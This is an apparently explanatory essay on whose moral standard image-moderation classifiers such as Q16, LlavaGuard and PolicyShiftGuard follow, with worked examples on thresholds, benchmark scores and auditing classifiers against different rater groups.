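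Salman and colleagues explain the problem mathematically for a simple linear classifier, and the same reasoning applies to Q16's prompts. Each step of ordinary gradient descent adds to a prompt only a mixture of the training images' embeddings and the prompt itself. Sixty images can therefore give it new content in at most 60 of the 512 dimensions. In the other 452, the prompt still contains only content from CLIP's embedding of the handwritten sentence. With 1,506 images this limit disappears, but the image encoder still doesn't change.

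Retraining the whole model would give the new labels more influence, if there are enough of them. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) took a network trained to tell men from women and retrained all its layers to recognise other features of faces. The original task stopped affecting the gender bias of the results after about 512 training images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. SMID has 1,674 clear images, so it might be enough to overwrite some of CLIP's associations but not others. For language models, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that bias in the data used for adaptation explained more of the final bias than the pre-trained model did.

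### Changing the raters or the model

To separate the raters' influence from the pre-trained model's, researchers would need at least two rater pools, A and B, and two pre-trained models, 1 and 2. Both pools would answer the same question about the same pictures. The researchers would then train one classifier for each combination of pool and model (A1, B1, A2 and B2) and run all four on a large set of new pictures, including many ordinary ones. A1 and B1 differ only in their raters, and A1 and A2 differ only in their model.

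If A1 and B1 disagreed on 2% of the pictures and A1 and A2 disagreed on 10%, the choice of model would matter more than the choice of raters. The researchers would also have to train classifiers on two random halves of pool A. If these also disagreed on 2% of the pictures, the difference between A1 and B1 might be due to chance.

No one seems to have published this complete experiment for inappropriate images, but researchers have done parts of it, mostly with text.

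Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, kept the model the same and varied who rated its training data. Three pools of Americans (African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither) rated the same 25,500 online comments, with about five ratings per comment from each pool. The researchers trained one copy of BERT, a pre-trained language model, on each pool's ratings. They tested the three copies on comments that other people had labelled, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

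| Test comments | Trained on "neither" pool | Trained on LGBTQ pool | Trained on African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a test of hate speech detection | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, from news sites | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The choice of raters affected the result. The LGBTQ pool's model did best on two of the tests and worst on the third, so no pool's model was best on all three. Some comments' scores differed a lot between models. One comment that supported gay rights and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin scored 0.52 with the "neither" model and 0.12 with the LGBTQ model, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it only with the "neither" model.

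But Goyal and colleagues picked such examples because the models differed most on them, and they do not report how many verdicts would change overall. They also do not compare models trained on different halves of one pool. Their recruitment probably made the pools more alike, since all raters were between 18 and 35 and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) had earlier found that classifiers trained on men's ratings behaved almost the same as those trained on women's, though these classifiers only counted words and used no pre-trained model.

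Q16 used the same labels to steer several versions of CLIP, so its results help somewhat with the other half of the experiment. The ResNet-50 version was wrong on 9.4% of the clear pictures and the best version on 3.7%, so the two must have disagreed on between 5.7% and 13.1% of them. The choice of model therefore affects the verdicts, but a weaker model's mistakes don't amount to a different moral standard.

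Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, show how large such differences can be. They also froze CLIP, but trained a classifier on moral judgements about written scenarios, such as "I punched my friend". Because CLIP puts texts and images in the same space, they could apply the classifier to pictures. On a collection of pornographic and harmless images, it scored 0.84 out of 1 with one version of CLIP and 0.24 with each of two others, on a measure that mainly rewards finding the immoral images. The moral labels were the same each time, and OpenAI had trained all three versions on the same web data. Models can evidently differ even when the same people's opinions went into them.

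On SMID, the three versions scored between 0.51 and 0.59, well below Q16's results, although the measures aren't directly comparable. The written scenarios came from other people, so the lower scores could reflect different moral standards, but they could also arise because a rule learned from sentences transfers badly to photographs. This study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Much of the material for a proper experiment on images already exists. DIVE has ratings from 30 groups for the same 1,000 pictures, which Rastogi and colleagues have compared with the outputs of two already trained safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Researchers could also use each group's ratings to steer CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of image safety classifiers, includes a classifier that starts from two prompts much like Q16's, with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of the moral words,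 and learns from different labels. Comparing it with Q16 would be easy, but the two differ in both the question and the raters, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of either.

Finding a second model that is really different is harder. The OpenCLIP models are public and built in the same way as CLIP, but some were trained on LAION-2B. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the makers of this dataset used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep. If a model trained on it gave the same result as CLIP, one reason could be that CLIP had helped select its training data.

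### What Q16 flagged

Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and on OpenImages, another large public collection. Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 images in ImageNet (3.0%) and 43,395 of 1,743,042 in OpenImages (2.5%).

For this search, Schramowski and Kersting trained the prompts again with a stricter cut-off, using only SMID pictures with an average rating below 1.5 as negative examples. They say they did this to target strongly offensive images. The stricter cut-off also makes the labels less dependent on the mix of raters, because an average below 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 is possible only if more than half of the raters chose 1, the most extreme answer.

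However, the stricter cut-off also widens the gap between the two groups of training pictures. The boundary now lies somewhere between pictures rated below 1.5 and those rated above 3.5. With no labelled pictures in between, its exact position depends on the training formula and on how CLIP arranges the space. The 96.3% accuracy is for the prompts trained with the cut-off at 2.5, not for this version. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged images people would also call inappropriate, or how many such images Q16 missed.

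In ImageNet, the classes with the most flagged images were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). A class has about 1,330 images on average, so Q16 flagged more than half of the gas masks. It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. The researchers say that most people would find objects such as guillotines morally questionable, but that a program for recognising objects may still need to learn from them.

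The ticks and spiders are more puzzling, because they are unpleasant rather than immoral. The prompts started out with the words "negative" and "positive", so Q16 may have learned to detect unpleasantness as much as wrongdoing. One could test this on pictures that are sad but not blameworthy, such as a funeral, using SMID's separate ratings of how pleasant each picture is. But Q16 was arguably right about the spiders for its official purpose, since Question 16 also covers images that might cause anxiety.

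Q16 also flagged more serious content in pictures that ImageNet labels only by object or animal, including swastikas, people in Ku Klux Klan uniforms, a bathtub with blood in it and a person murdered with a screwdriver. It found several misogynistic pictures that earlier researchers had missed when searching ImageNet by hand.

In OpenImages, the classifier flagged a photograph of the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, with American soldiers posing in front of dead bodies. The dataset labeled it "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face". People had looked at the picture closely enough to draw boxes around the objects in it, but their task was to identify those objects, and the available labels did not include torture.

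### The makers' own warnings

Schramowski and colleagues note that what Q16 classifies as inappropriate may depend on the people who collected SMID's photographs and on CLIP itself, as well as on the raters. They can't say what CLIP contributes, and outsiders could hardly find out from its training data because OpenAI has not released it. They also note that cultures may differ in what they find inappropriate, and that Q16 relies on average ratings even where raters disagreed. For such disagreements, they suggest modelling each rater separately, as Davani and colleagues did for text.

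Norms also change, so the researchers expect that the data, the classifier and the documentation will all need updating. A frozen encoder makes the classifier easier to update, because new labels require only two new prompts. But the encoder also keeps the associations in captions written before 2021, however recent the labels are.

The researchers admit that automation could tempt dataset makers to skip the human review that Q16 is meant to support. To save reviewers work, Q16 comes with a program that writes ten captions for each flagged image and displays the most common words as a cloud. The cloud can hide rare but terrible content, so the researchers advise looking at infrequent words too. Among the OpenImages pictures whose captions mentioned zombies, some showed costumes and make-up, while others showed real scenes. The researchers did not test the captions, and the program that writes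 them is partly built on CLIP and may repeat CLIP's mistakes, so reviewers need to look at the pictures themselves.

The researchers also regret that Q16 can give only two verdicts. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, make the same criticism of earlier work and use SMID to train a classifier that judges five moral concerns separately, such as care and fairness. They also retrained the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, which should give the raters somewhat more influence than in Q16. They then used this classifier to label pictures from ImageNet and LAION, and trained a new version of CLIP on the result. The classifier, rather than people, supplied the moral labels for 84% of the new model's 15,000 training images, so any mistake it made about SMID's standard could carry over into the new model.

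Users of Q16 can change what influences its judgments without noticing. The paper's searches used the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, but the published code defaults to ViT-L/14, a larger version released after the researchers submitted their paper. Anyone who downloads Q16 and runs it on ImageNet therefore uses the same raters' labels but a different pre-trained model, and is unlikely to get the same 40,501 images.

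## Fitting the classifier to the task and the user

One verdict may not suit everyone who uses a classifier, even with the same raters and the same version of CLIP. A researcher who trains a program to recognise objects may need the pictures of revolvers that Q16 flagged in ImageNet. The maker of an app for small children probably wants none of them, and a news archive that hid every picture of a gun would lose much of the history it is meant to preserve. Q16 receives only the picture, so its verdict is the same in each of these settings.

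An operator can respond by moving the threshold or by giving the classifier written rules. Moving the threshold is enough if the settings differ only in how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose that reviewers at a children's app and at a news archive would reject the same pictures, and that p is the probability that they would reject a particular one. Flagging it risks a false positive, with probability 1 − p and cost C_FP. Passing it risks a false negative, with probability p and cost C_FN. Flagging is cheaper on average when

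p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the app's maker thinks a missed picture is 20 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold should be 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05. If the archive thinks hiding a document is four times as bad as showing something upsetting, its threshold should be 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

Now suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 pictures into four groups:

| Score | Pictures | Pictures that reviewers would reject |
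|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 |

With the costs above, the total cost of the mistakes depends on the threshold as follows:

| Lowest score flagged | False positives | False negatives | Cost to the app | Cost to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 214 | 14 | 494 | 870 |
| 0.50 | 34 | 34 | 714 | 170 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 64 | 1,284 | 80 |

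The app does best with the lowest threshold and the archive with the highest. A threshold of 0.5 isn't the best choice for either, even though it looks neutral. Somebody at the app has to decide how many harmless pictures children may lose to avoid seeing one bad one. The numbers 20 and 4 can't come from the pictures or the raters.

Schramowski and colleagues wanted Q16 to catch all potentially inappropriate content because, in its original use, a person would review the flagged images, so false positives would do very little harm.

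The formula works only if the scores are real probabilities, which Q16's probably aren't. Its training pictures were all clear cases, and 57% of them were inappropriate. Even if the scores were accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.5 would mean only about a 1.5% chance that a picture is inappropriate in a collection where 2% of pictures are. An operator would have to rate a sample of its own pictures to find out what probabilities the scores correspond to.

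A threshold also can't help when two settings require opposite decisions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for a range of imaginary services. Its news archive allows real bloodshed in news pictures and blocks gore from films and games, while its gaming platform allows gore from games and blocks real bloodshed. A classifier that gives each picture one score would have to score real bloodshed lower than gore from games for the archive, and higher for the gaming platform. The archive's rules also allow real revolvers but block toy guns and lightsabers, to keep out entertainment.

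### Q16 in LAION-5B

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected a much larger set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web so that researchers outside large companies could train models like CLIP. The team, which included Schramowski, ran Q16 and a separate classifier for sexual content over the images.

They followed the advice not to delete the images Q16 flags. Instead, they tagged them and let each user decide, "depending on their task", whether to include them. They also asked developers to state which tagged images a model had learned from. In their answer to Question 16, they say the dataset contains sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, and they warn against relying on the tags to create a "production-ready" subset, partly because opinions differ between cultures.

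LAION-5B was too large to keep the human review. If Q16 flagged 3% of its images, as it did in ImageNet, someone would have to check about 175 million pictures. At one picture per second, day and night, that would take one person more than five years. For most of the dataset, then, Q16's tag will be the only judgement of whether an image is inappropriate.

A tag also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on the English part of LAION-5B, including the tagged images.

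The LAION researchers made an exception for illegal content, which they tried to remove using CLIP embeddings, but some remained. After links to suspected images of child sexual abuse were found in the dataset, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing the dataset with specialist organisations' lists of known illegal material. No user's task makes such images acceptable, so it would make no sense to leave the decision to users.

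### Q16 as a measuring instrument

The next use, in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), changed more. The paper examines how often Stable Diffusion produces inappropriate pictures and whether a new method can prevent this. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the user's request. The new method adds a second text, a list of unwanted things such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". At each step, the program computes how this list would change the picture and shifts it in the opposite direction.

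To test the method, they collected I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 real user requests found with 26 search terms such as "bullying" and "bodily fluids". They generated ten pictures per request and counted a picture as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or if NudeNet, a nudity detector, found exposed genitalia. Q16 is poor at recognising explicit nudity because SMID contains hardly any, so they needed NudeNet as well.

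| Version of Stable Diffusion | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| 1.4, unchanged | 39% |
| With the method, weak setting | 29% |
| Medium setting | 19% |
| Strong setting | 13% |
| Maximum setting | 9% |

No person checks the images in this procedure, so every false positive is counted in the result. The researchers say that Q16 tends to flag harmless images and that its false positive rate is roughly equal to the figures for the maximum setting. The remaining 9% could therefore be almost all harmless images.

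If t is the true share of inappropriate pictures, d the share of these that the classifiers detect, and f the share of harmless pictures they flag, then

share flagged = t × d + (1 − t) × f

With f = 0.09 and, for illustration, d = 0.9, a measured 39% corresponds to a true share of about 37%, a measured 13% to about 5%, and a measured 9% to zero. The strong setting would then have removed 87% of the inappropriate pictures, rather than the 67% calculated from the raw figures. Once a method's measured share is down to about 9%, further improvement hardly shows. The correction is uncertain because f may differ between sets of pictures. The researchers noticed that Q16 often still flags a picture in which the method has greatly reduced the offending content.

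The problem is worse for another of their measures, the highest share of flagged pictures a user should expect from any one of 25 requests. This share was 96% for the unchanged generator and still 60% at the maximum setting. With more requests, one will eventually return many false positives. For 200 requests about shocking content, the share was close to 100% even at the maximum setting, which the researchers attribute largely to Q16.

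Using Q16 to score image generators also gives SMID's raters a new kind of influence, because a developer who wants a better I2P score has to produce pictures that Q16 passes, whatever the generator's users think of them. The I2P paper defines inappropriate content in the words of Question 16, which ask about offence and anxiety, but the classifier learned from ratings of morality. For nudity, the researchers set the standard themselves by counting only exposed genitalia. They acknowledge that the test does not necessarily reflect people's differing opinions. But information about whose standard a score reflects is easily lost, even when the same people publish both the Q16 and I2P papers. Their appendix describes SMID's ratings as coming from studies in the USA, although a third of the raters were students in Melbourne.

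CLIP also affects the test twice, because the website where the researchers found the requests uses it to match pictures to search terms, and Q16 uses it to judge the results. If CLIP wrongly represents some kind of offensive picture as harmless, the test may leave out requests for such pictures, and Q16 may miss the pictures when they appear in the results.

### Classifiers that read the rules

Developers can now build classifiers that take a written policy as input along with the image. These policy-conditioned classifiers usually start from a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. When the rules change, the operator edits the policy, ideally without retraining the classifier.

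An early example is *LlavaGuard* (2024), from a team that again included Schramowski and Kersting. Its default policy has nine categories of unsafe content. The team found that it adjusts to exceptions in the policy much better than a competing classifier, ImageGuard. But Piao, Yan and colleagues point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) that LlavaGuard's operators can't add a new category, only exempt an existing one or adjust the rules within it.

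Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed SafeVision to remove this limit by letting an operator describe a new category in the policy text. It can return a label alone or a label with an explanation. It scored 92.0% on a dataset the researchers built from LAION images, and 91.3% on 2,863 hand-labelled images.

The way they trained it makes it harder to say whose policy it learned. Four vision-language models had to agree on a category before an image entered the first dataset. After each round of training, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, examined the images that SafeVision had misclassified. If they showed something the policy didn't cover, GPT-4o rewrote the policy. Three other models and SafeVision itself then voted on which images to keep. SafeVision's own vote had the weight

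w × √(number of the round)

and the other three shared the rest. With w = 0.25, its vote would count for 25% in the first round and 50% in the fourth. The researchers' reason is that SafeVision becomes more accurate over time, and the procedure probably does remove some bad labels. But it can also remove correctly labelled images that SafeVision gets wrong, which would make its standard look more consistent than the original one. Even in use, another language model first rewrites the operator's policy into a standard format, so the operator should check that the new version still means the same.

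A classifier may also appear to follow a policy only because the policy matches its default judgments. Piao and colleagues designed SafeEditBench, released in March 2026, to detect this. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 such pairs under five policies. They labelled none of the pictures unsafe under the most permissive policy, not even one of self-harm, and 59% unsafe under the strictest, including one of a couple embracing. A classifier that applies common sense instead of the policy will fail on both of those policies.

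Piao and colleagues found that models trained on a single policy did badly on others and also became worse at following instructions in general. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared six specialised safety models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, on SafeEditBench. The general model scored 48.7 out of 100 on macro-F1, an average of F1 over the two verdicts, while the specialised models scored between 27.5 and 45.6.

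The best of the six was a version of SafeGuard-VL, the classifier that Piao and colleagues propose. The full version first learns to describe unsafe details in about 100,000 pictures without giving a verdict. In the second stage, it judges pictures under a given policy and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label for that picture and policy. Song and colleagues tested a version trained only in the second stage, so their result may understate what the full version can do.

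### Separating facts from rules

Song and colleagues published PolicyShiftBench, a larger test of policy-conditioned classifiers, in July 2026. They keep the question of what an image shows apart from the question of whether a policy allows it. They get the correct answers in four steps:

1. Three AI models answer 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows real modern weapons, visible tattoos or a medical context.
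2. The majority answer to each question becomes a recorded fact about the image.
3. A short program applies a policy to these facts. The policy for schools blocks an image if it shows a real weapon, a toy weapon, a combat sport or any of eight other things.
4. Each test case combines seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The correct answer is "block" if at least one of the seven blocks the image.

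The only relevant fact about a plain photograph of a revolver on a table is that it shows a real modern weapon. The violence policy for schools blocks the photograph, and the policies for news archives and social media allow it, without anyone having to decide whether it is inappropriate in itself.

The test has 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies, about 7.5 per image. Of the 265 images, 262 are allowed in some cases and blocked in others, so a model that judges by the image alone can't do well. Half of the cases use 16 policies that also appear in the researchers' training data. The other half use 12 policies that the researchers left out of that data, to test whether a model can follow rules it hasn't seen.

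This design makes it possible to trace any change of verdict to a particular rule. But the facts come from models, and people checked only a sample of the results. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, but most of the 53 questions are easy for any given picture, since few pictures contain things like pork, credit cards or swastikas. The remaining 2.5% amount to about 1.3 disputed facts per image. Models that learned from similar data can also agree on the same mistake.

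In the human check, reviewers who saw the image and the policies but not the official answer matched that answer 88% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. When they saw the official answer, they called it reasonable in 95% of cases. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because accepting an answer is easier than reaching it independently, and the reviewers were not outsiders. There is also reason to expect disagreement, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that violations inferred from separate features tend to outnumber those that human raters find when they judge the rule directly.

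### Scores for following a change of policy

Ordinary accuracy can hide a failure to read the policy. Half of the correct answers are "block", so a model that blocks everything is right half of the time. Song and colleagues therefore introduced the Policy Shift Score. For each image and category of risk, they list all pairs of cases with different correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right both times:

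score for one image and category = pairs with both answers right ÷ all such pairs

The final score is the average over all images and categories that have such pairs. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers by coin toss would score about 25 out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 73.8% | 64.8 |
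| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL (second stage only) | 53.4% | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since July 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the best current models follow a policy.

The two models at the top are the researchers' own. They trained them on matched pairs, in which the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. For such pairs, the training adds the loss

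L = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

where s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for the answer "block" under the two policies, and m is the gap that the researchers want between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6. A model that ignores the policy gives both the same score, so its loss is always m. Without this term, the average F1 of the larger model fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering also gave worse results than training it to answer directly.

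Part of PolicyShiftGuard-7B's lead over Gemini probably comes from training on policies in the same format. On the 12 policies that the researchers held back, Gemini was more accurate, at 78.3% against 69.9%. Much of the difference comes from one unusual policy, for a bank's identity checks, which blocks every image that does not show an identity document or a bank card. In the privacy cases among the held-back policies, Gemini was right 92% of the time and PolicyShiftGuard-7B only 15%. The bank's policy blocks even a landscape photograph, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B apparently let such pictures through because they were harmless. The Policy Shift Score probably misses most of this failure, because only one of the held-back policies concerns privacy, so no pair of cases switches between two privacy policies.

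Speed may still be the deciding factor for a large service. PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 0.16 seconds per case in these tests, and Gemini took about 6 seconds.

### Settings for a single user

Operators can also let each user choose. LAION's public search page had separate switches for pornography and for other inappropriate content. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues recommend different settings of their method for different people, because a professional artist doesn't need the same protection as a four-year-old. The weak setting usually removes superficial blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave the nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting may put a nude figure in a bikini, and the strong setting may put it in something more like a dress.

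All four settings work from the same list of unwanted things, so they have the same limitation as a threshold. Someone who can't bear blood but likes classical paintings would have to accept clothes on the nudes to see less blood, or edit the list, which the method allows because the list is ordinary text. The researchers warn that others could use the same technique for censorship, or reverse it to produce mainly offensive pictures. They ask anyone who uses it to disclose what it suppresses.

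Lei and colleagues go further in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) by giving an image generator a profile of the user, because age, mental health and personal beliefs can affect what someone wants to avoid. This could spare people from writing their own lists. But the profile will often be wrong about an individual, since raters' general traits predicted their answers much less well than their past answers did. A woman whose brother hanged himself may never want to see a noose, and her age and religion won't reveal this. A record of the pictures she has chosen to hide might, but then the operator would hold very private information about her.

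A personal setting also controls only what one person sees. It can't be used to decide what goes into a shared training set, or whether other people may look at a humiliating picture of somebody who never agreed to it.

### The author of the policy

One objection to policy-conditioned classifiers is that whoever writes the policy still makes the moral choice. This is clearly true of PolicyShiftBench. Its social media policy blocks pictures of women's nipples but allows bare male chests. Its policy for global brands blocks beef, pork, alcohol and tattoos because each might offend somebody. The policy describes this as "Maximum Neutrality", but a restaurant that serves steak might not consider blocking beef neutral.

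The list of facts also affects whose standard the classifier applies. A policy in PolicyShiftBench can refer only to the 53 things that the models looked for, and some of these are themselves judgements, such as whether a picture counts as a news or history record. The social media policy blocks real corpses except in such records, so its verdict on a photograph like the one from Bucha depends on that judgement. The nudity policies have no exception for news, so a picture like the one of the girl fleeing napalm would have to pass as art or medical education, and some of the policies would block it even then.

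Turning the text into a program can change the standard again. The English text of the social media policy allows medical and educational content. The program that implements it blocks exposed nipples unless the picture is art or shows a cultural custom or a sport, so it would block the breast cancer photographs that Instagram wrongly removed in Brazil. A model that follows the English text could reasonably allow them, and the test would count this as a mistake.

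This contradiction is also a reason to write policies down. Readers can find it by comparing the policy with the program, and one added exception would fix it. They couldn't find a similar mistake by reading Q16's two adjusted embeddings. Writing a policy down doesn't settle who should write it, but it at least gives people specific rules to dispute.

The objection also depends on the author's text deciding the verdict. For Llama Guard 4, which had a Policy Shift Score of 1.6, it almost never did. When a policy change altered the correct answer, the model nearly always answered wrongly under at least one of the two policies, usually because it gave the same answer under both. Even if an operator published a careful policy and consulted every user about it, the model's verdicts would still follow the standard it learned in training.

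## Testing whose standard a finished classifier follows

Anyone who can run a classifier can test whose standard it follows, even without knowing how its makers trained it. They run it on a set of images, ask people from several named groups to judge the same images, and count how often its labels differ from each group's judgements. This can show which group's judgements the classifier matches most closely, but rarely why, because raters, training images and pre-trained models can all produce the same errors.

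An audit has six steps:

1. Choose images that resemble those the classifier will have to judge, and add more of the kinds that matter most.
2. Have people from each group rate every image, with the same question for everyone.
3. Compute the classifier's errors against each group separately.
4. Run the classifier on matched images that differ in one feature.
5. Report how much the results could change with other images and other raters.
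6. Repeat the audit as norms and the classifier change.

### Choosing images and collecting ratings

A random sample of a service's images usually contains too few harmful ones to measure a classifier's miss rate precisely. If 2% of the images are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20. A classifier that misses five of them has a miss rate of 25%, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With 200 harmful images and the same miss rate, the margin would be about 6 points.

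The auditor therefore has to add images that are likely to be harmful, and should not use the classifier to find them. An audit of flagged images can find false positives, but not harmful images that the classifier missed. User complaints and images picked out by members of each group are better sources. To estimate error rates for the whole service, the auditor then has to weight the added images so that they count only as much as they would in the ordinary stream.

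Each group needs enough raters for a stable judgement on every image, and the auditor should combine ratings in the same way for all groups. If the auditor used a majority vote for women and an average for men, the difference in method could look like a difference between the two groups' judgements.

### Misses that count for one group or both

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 1,000 images. Most raters in group A find 200 of them harmful, and the classifier misses 50 of these, or 25%. Most raters in group B find 240 harmful, and the classifier misses 108, or 45%. The two sets overlap, because both groups object to 150 of the images:

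| Who finds the image harmful | Images | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Only group A | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Only group B | 90 | 78 | 87% |

A miss on one of the 150 shared images counts against the classifier in both rates, so these images are little help in determining whose standard it follows. Among the disputed images, which are more informative, the classifier catches 60% of those that only A objects to and 13% of those that only B objects to.

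Group B is also stricter, so the classifier might follow B's standard with a higher threshold, in which case it would rarely flag an image that B accepts. Suppose it flags 250 images, including 88 that neither group minds. It then wrongly flags 100 of the 800 images that A accepts (12.5%) and 118 of the 760 that B accepts (15.5%). Judged by B's standard, it both wrongly flags and misses more images than when judged by A's, so a lenient version of B's standard doesn't explain its verdicts well. Its verdicts match A's on 85% of the images and B's on 77%.

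All these error rates depend on the threshold. An auditor who can see the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts can also compute the AUC for each group, which does not depend on the threshold.

### Changing one feature

To find out which features of the images cause the difference in miss rates, the auditor can make pairs of images that differ in only one respect. For example, one image could show a man exercising and the other a woman exercising in the same clothes and pose.

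The groups should rate both versions too. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of the pictures with men and 35% of those with women, while the share of raters who object rises from 4% to 6% in group A and from 10% to 38% in group B. The classifier's verdicts shift about as much as group B's judgements. Without the ratings, the auditor would know that the person's sex affects the verdict, but not that one of the groups reacts the same way.

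Editing an image can also leave traces that affect the score. The auditor can check for this by editing something irrelevant, such as the colour of a wall, which should leave the verdicts unchanged.

### Other images and other raters

In the example with groups A and B, the miss rates differ by 20 percentage points. The textbook formula for two separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 29 points. But these samples share 150 images, and an unusually easy or hard image among them moves both rates in the same direction.

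The auditor can account for this by resampling. A computer draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each image together with its verdict and both groups' ratings, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results would run from about 14 to 26 points. The overlap makes the estimate more precise here.

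This interval is still too narrow, because other members of group B might have objected to different images. The auditor should therefore resample the raters within each group as well. The auditor can also split group A into random halves and compute the classifier's miss rate against each. If the miss rates for the two halves typically differ by 15 points, a 20-point gap between A and B is weak evidence that the groups differ.

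An auditor who repeats an audit should keep the old images and ratings and add new ones. If the old version of the classifier makes more errors when measured against the new ratings than against the old ones, the raters' standard has probably changed. If a new version makes more errors against the old ratings than the old version did, the classifier has changed.

### Three safety checks on DIVE's pictures

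Rastogi and colleagues did part of such an audit with the 1,000 pictures in DIVE, whose makers had recruited a demographically balanced pool of raters. They compared the classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma with the majority vote of the five raters trained in safety policy, who labeled 24% of the pictures unsafe. ShieldGemma labeled 25% unsafe and LlavaGuard 34%.

The similar rates hide a lot of disagreement. All three called the same picture unsafe in only 88 cases, or 9%, and all three called it safe in about 51%. From these figures, one can work out that roughly 240 pictures received only one "unsafe" verdict, which is about half of all the pictures that received any. Agreement was lowest on what counts as harmful bias:

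| Type of picture | Number in DIVE | All three said "unsafe" | All three said "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 16 (4%) | 307 (68%) |
| Sexual content | 300 | 51 (17%) | 115 (38%) |
| Violence | 250 | 21 (8%) | 87 (35%) |

The researchers then used the judgement of DIVE's own raters as the reference. They took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, then used the most common of these scores for each picture. By this standard, both classifiers and the policy raters missed a large share of the harmful bias pictures and a smaller share of the sexual ones. The policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violence than on bias, but ShieldGemma did not.

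One possible reason is that a diverse pool notices insults that developers and policy raters overlook. But DIVE's raters had also read the request for each picture. One request was for "a group of typical scientists", and a picture of several men in laboratory coats is a stereotype mainly because of the word "typical". A classifier given only the picture can't detect this, and one whose policy has no category for stereotypes will miss them whoever rated its training images. The reference also uses the higher of two scores, so it counts raters who weren't bothered themselves but expected others to be.

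The choice of pictures also affects the results, even when the raters' standard stays the same. The policy raters' 24% applies to a set that Rastogi and colleagues had selected for disagreement. In the original collection, a majority of the policy raters called about 53% of the pictures unsafe.

The comparison also cannot show whether the policy raters differ from the others because of their policy training or their personal background, since the researchers have no demographic information about the policy raters. Black raters agreed with the policy raters about bias more than other raters did, which counts against the simple view that safety policies reflect only what White people object to.

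### "Racy" pictures of women

Much of the other evidence concerns gender. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these tools score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's tool gave a raciness score of 96% to a photograph of two women in underwear and 14% to one of two men in underwear. Google's tool gave its highest raciness score to a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination, and Amazon's tool labelled the same picture "explicit nudity".

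The journalists also posted the two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the women's picture got eight views and the men's got 655. This fits their suspicion that LinkedIn limits the reach of pictures with high scores, but two posts are too few to prove it.

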